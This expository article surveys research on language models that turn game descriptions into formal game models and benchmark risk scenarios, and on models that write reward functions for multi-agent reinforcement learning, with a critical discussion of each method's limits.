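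Getting a game right at least once is not enough for someone who doesn't know the answer. With the full method, GPT-4o translated Kuhn poker correctly in two attempts out of five. An analyst with five different trees for a new problem would have to work out which, if any, was right. Across all the games, GPT-4o got 75 of 90 attempts right, including all 35 for games without hidden information and 40 of 55 for the rest. These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better, but the analyst would still need a way to check the result.

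### Valid code with the wrong payoffs

In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) represented games with logic instead of trees. They used the programming language Prolog to write a general description of how games proceed. GPT-4o, given the prisoner's dilemma as an example, then filled in the players, moves and payoffs of a particular game. A user can query the finished program to find, for example, which moves would give the first player 5 points.

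The code had valid syntax in 98% of cases but matched the description in only 88%. The gap was wider in a second study, *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote valid code almost every time, but only about 77% of their games were correct.

Suppose a story says that two suspects will each get five years in prison if both confess, and the translation records this as 5 instead of −5. Prolog accepts either number. The second study added a test that can catch such errors, but only if someone already knows what type of game the story describes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's outcomes must rank from best to worst as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, and the missing minus sign breaks that order.

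GameInterpreter did better on the descriptions from the first study, nearly all of which described two-by-two games. Deng and colleagues used the same settings as Mensfelt and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, and GameInterpreter translated all 112 descriptions correctly, 102 at the first attempt and 10 at the second. The trees it produces can also represent longer games with hidden information.

### Programs that run the game

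Writing out a tree is impractical for a large game, so later researchers have models write a program that computes positions as they arise. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a model reads a game's rules and records of past play, then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move and check whether the game has ended. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method, uses the program to simulate many continuations and choose a move. Five of the paper's ten games have hidden information, and for those the model also writes code to estimate what a player can't see.

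*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models for the same job. For games with hidden information, the programs they write must include a function that invents a complete history consistent with what one player has seen, including, for example, a possible hand of cards for the opponent. The planner can play without any training, but it plays the intended game only if the code is correct. A programmer can partly check the code by replaying moves from past games and comparing the results with the records. But the records don't cover situations that never came up, and a new dispute has no records.

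These projects leave the planning or solving to ordinary software, and there is evidence that this is wise. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on random zero-sum payoff tables with no story attached. The model proposed four solutions to each table, and only the best was counted. It came close to an equilibrium for 34% of two-by-two tables, 18% of three-by-three and 2% of five-by-five, although it did well on famous games it could recognise by name. Special training raised the five-by-five figure to 61%. Larger models may well do better, but linear programming solves every such table exactly.

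### What the descriptions already contain

The test descriptions specify the players, their possible actions and how they rank the outcomes. GPT-4o itself wrote most of the stories in Mensfelt and colleagues' dataset, each to match a known game, so every story has a right answer. The three siblings dividing their mother's belongings have no such description. A model could decide whether a sibling's husband counts as a player, whether the siblings can sell the piano, and how much years of caring are worth. The resulting game tree might look plausible and pass every syntax test, but nobody could tell whether it was right from the siblings' own account, which doesn't settle these points.

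Even a clear story may leave out details the solution depends on. Half of the two-by-two descriptions in that dataset contain no numbers, and Deng and colleagues accepted any payoffs that fitted the text. Suppose Ana wins if two coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If a translation gives Ana 1 for any match and 0 otherwise, Ben shows heads half the time in equilibrium. If it gives her 3 for matching heads, 1 for matching tails and 0 otherwise, he shows heads only a quarter of the time. Both translations fit the story, so both would count as correct, even though Ben's equilibrium strategy differs between them.

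Deng and colleagues describe work by Constantinos Daskalakis and others, who turned stories into game trees by having a language model add choices the characters could have made but didn't. This addresses incomplete lists of actions more directly than translation does. But each added branch leads to events that never happened in the story, and somebody still has to decide how much the characters would have valued those events.

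### Turning 604 risks into games

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn descriptions of AI risks into games. They began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged that 604 of them involved strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each to one or more of six standard two-by-two games. For every match, it wrote a story from each player's point of view, named two actions for each player, and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. GPT-5.1 also graded the resulting scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game, and the researchers kept 1,535 of the 1,816.

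Each risk matched three games on average, partly because Cobben and colleagues told the model to be generous with matches, and partly because a description of a risk contains little about what the parties want. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The minister would most like to build them while the rival holds back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister preferred that both sides hold back, it could be a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. GPT-5.1 was given a game each time and wrote payoffs to fit it, so it never had to work out which game the parties were playing.

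Cobben and colleagues checked the scenarios with a program, which confirmed that 1,530 of the 1,535 payoff tables had the right order for their game. Two members of the team read 30 stories without seeing the payoffs and chose the same game for 26 of them. The researchers also replaced the payoffs with random numbers in the same order, 1,000 times for each scenario. This hardly affected the ranking of the tested models. But in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight, the outcome with the highest total payoff changed in 67% of the draws.

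These are good checks of whether the stories, the payoffs and the games' names agree. Like the tests of the Los Angeles airport schedules, they can't establish that people in such a situation would have those payoffs.

### The same game with and without its story

Cobben and colleagues then asked 15 models to recommend an action to each player. When the models read the stories, their two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The researchers also gave 14 of the models only the payoffs, with the actions renamed A and B. The table shows how often a model recommended cooperation to both players in the 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

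| Model | Story | Bare payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

On average, the 14 models recommended the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91% of the bare tables. Adding the numbers to the story had a smaller effect, raising the share of equilibrium outcomes by 7.7 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed, while the GPT-5 models reached the highest total much less often.

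Removing the stories made a difference, possibly because the payoffs had left out something that mattered in them. In another scenario, two psychiatrists are recruiting patients for a drug trial, and each can explain the risks fully or cut corners. The patients appear throughout the story, but they are not players and have no payoffs. A psychiatrist who cared enough about them would have different utilities, and the game might not be a prisoner's dilemma.

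The models may instead have recognised the bare table as a textbook exercise and given the textbook answer, or they may have responded to the moral tone of the stories. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a solver given only the table will recommend cutting corners, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost always recommended cooperation when given stories of this kind.

A sentence added to a story can also create a game that nobody intended. Cobben and colleagues tested whether contracts would improve the results of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In Chicken, they told each player that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve, but didn't tell either player that they were bound themselves. Going straight is the best reply to a player who must swerve, so the models often recommended it, and the share of crashes rose from 6% to 38%. This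 was in effect a hypergame, in which each player was mistaken about the other's options.

### A reward can be tested by training on it

A programmer who is unsure about a reward function can test it by training an agent on it, provided there is some other measure of success. Eureka (Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, 2023) automated this process for a single agent. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then wrote several reward functions. The system trained an agent with them and sent statistics about the training to GPT-4, which revised the functions over repeated rounds. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that on 29 simulated robot tasks, GPT-4's rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of cases, with an average improvement of 52%.

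With several learners, the model must also handle credit assignment. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, March 2026) applied a similar loop to teams in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and the team scores 20 points for each soup it delivers. In each of two rounds, a language model wrote four reward programs. The system rejected any that crashed or broke certain limits, and briefly trained a team with each of the others. It then reported how evenly each program's bonuses were split between the cooks, whether both cooks tended to earn them at the same time, and how closely one cook's actions depended on the other's. The system chose the winning program solely by the score for delivered soups.

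| Kitchen | Score with the default reward | Score with the model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

The improvement was greatest in the ring-shaped kitchen, where the cooks easily block each other. (Urgun and Gungor report that deliveries there rose from 0.15 to 7.65 per game and call this nearly a 12-fold increase. The first number is probably a misprint for 0.65, which fits both the score of 13 and the 12-fold increase.)

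The default reward in this experiment was given only for delivered soups. The results therefore show that bonuses for intermediate steps help, which people already knew, but not that a model writes better bonuses than a person. Urgun and Gungor don't name the language model they used. They report how much scores varied between games but not between training runs, so part of the improvement may be luck.

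### One reward for a family of tasks

In October, the more ambitious *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol to write a single reward program that would work across several related tasks, including unseen ones. The model could read the source code, watch recordings of play, write its own programs to analyse them, and request up to two trial training runs for each draft. It produced six candidates for each family of tasks, and a fixed formula selected the one that improved most on the development tasks. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new teams on two unseen tasks.

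The analysis sometimes found problems that an average score would have hidden. In one kitchen, the model found that the cooks never used the second pot and wrote a reward that led them to use both. In a battle between five soldiers and six, the soldiers trained with the first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 games. The model analyzed the fighting, removed a penalty that each soldier received for dying, and revised several other terms, and soldiers trained with the next draft won 238 games.

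Urgun compared the final rewards with the ones built into the benchmarks, which include human-written bonuses, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot. Scores in the two unseen kitchens were 58% and 53% higher with GARDEN. In the combat game, Urgun also tested two simpler methods, one that gave the model fixed reports on training and one that imitated Eureka. The table shows the share of battles won, averaged over ten training runs.

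| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units against 10 | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3% | 74.6% | none |
| Eureka-style | 87.6% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Fixed reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 155 |

Against the 11 marines, every model-written reward did far better than the built-in one. GARDEN's lead over the simpler methods is smaller, and it used more than four times as much input text as either of them. Urgun ran only one search with each method, so the methods might rank differently in a second search. Urgun also kept the built-in bonuses at full strength throughout training, although the standard settings for the cooking game phase them out, and had looked at one of the two unseen battles in pilot tests. Both may have favoured GARDEN.

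The searches used little computing compared with OpenAI Five. Each needed at most 33 training runs of about five million steps, and everything ran on one graphics processor. But people had already supplied the simulators, the learning algorithm, the choice of related tasks, the weight of the bonuses and the formula for choosing a winner. Most importantly, they had supplied the score, which defined success in the two systems as delivering soups or winning battles. The model searched for bonuses that helped agents learn to do this.

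This job is still useful, because the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often wrote rewards that encouraged the wrong behaviour. No mathematical guarantee rules out the same mistake in the language models' rewards, but testing every candidate against the true score guards against it in practice. Both systems used only one learning algorithm, so their rewards might work less well with another.

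### Are hand-written rewards becoming obsolete?

Su and colleagues argued in January 2026 that engineers lose much of what they mean when they turn "collaborate efficiently" into a weighted sum. The researchers say that a language model already encodes a good deal about what collaboration looks like, can revise the reward when agents find a loophole, and lets people read the objective in ordinary language. They also claim that an instruction such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" would apply equally to 2 robots or 20.

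Su and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from single-agent systems, such as Eureka, and they conceded several limits. A model may write a reward that looks right but is unsafe. Language is ambiguous, so different models could write quite different rewards from the same sentence. Demonstrations had typically involved 2 to 10 agents, and the field had no standard tests for objectives written in words. They proposed five experiments to test their claims but didn't run them.

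GARDEN has since compared model-written and human-written rewards for teams, which is part of the first experiment. Su and colleagues also wanted to measure how many hours of human work the models save, but Urgun counted only the models' calls and text. The second experiment is meant to test whether one specification works in new conditions. GARDEN's rewards worked in new conditions within a family of tasks, but Urgun developed separate rewards for cooking and combat. Urgun trained teams of at most 10 members, so the results don't address the proposed tests with up to 50. Neither system's reward was changed in response to a new instruction during training, and neither system was used to test whether people understand a written objective better than code.

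The later results also don't address ambiguity, because a precise score decided which reward was best. In one of the proposed experiments, somebody announces halfway through training that "safety is now paramount", and Su and colleagues translate this into a reward of 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × safety. Suppose one way of running a warehouse scores 1 for speed and 0.8 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.95. The formula favours the faster, more dangerous one, by 0.86 to 0.815, but the manager who made the announcement may well have wanted the other. More training runs can't settle which translation is right. Somebody has to ask the manager how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety, and the manager may never have thought about it.
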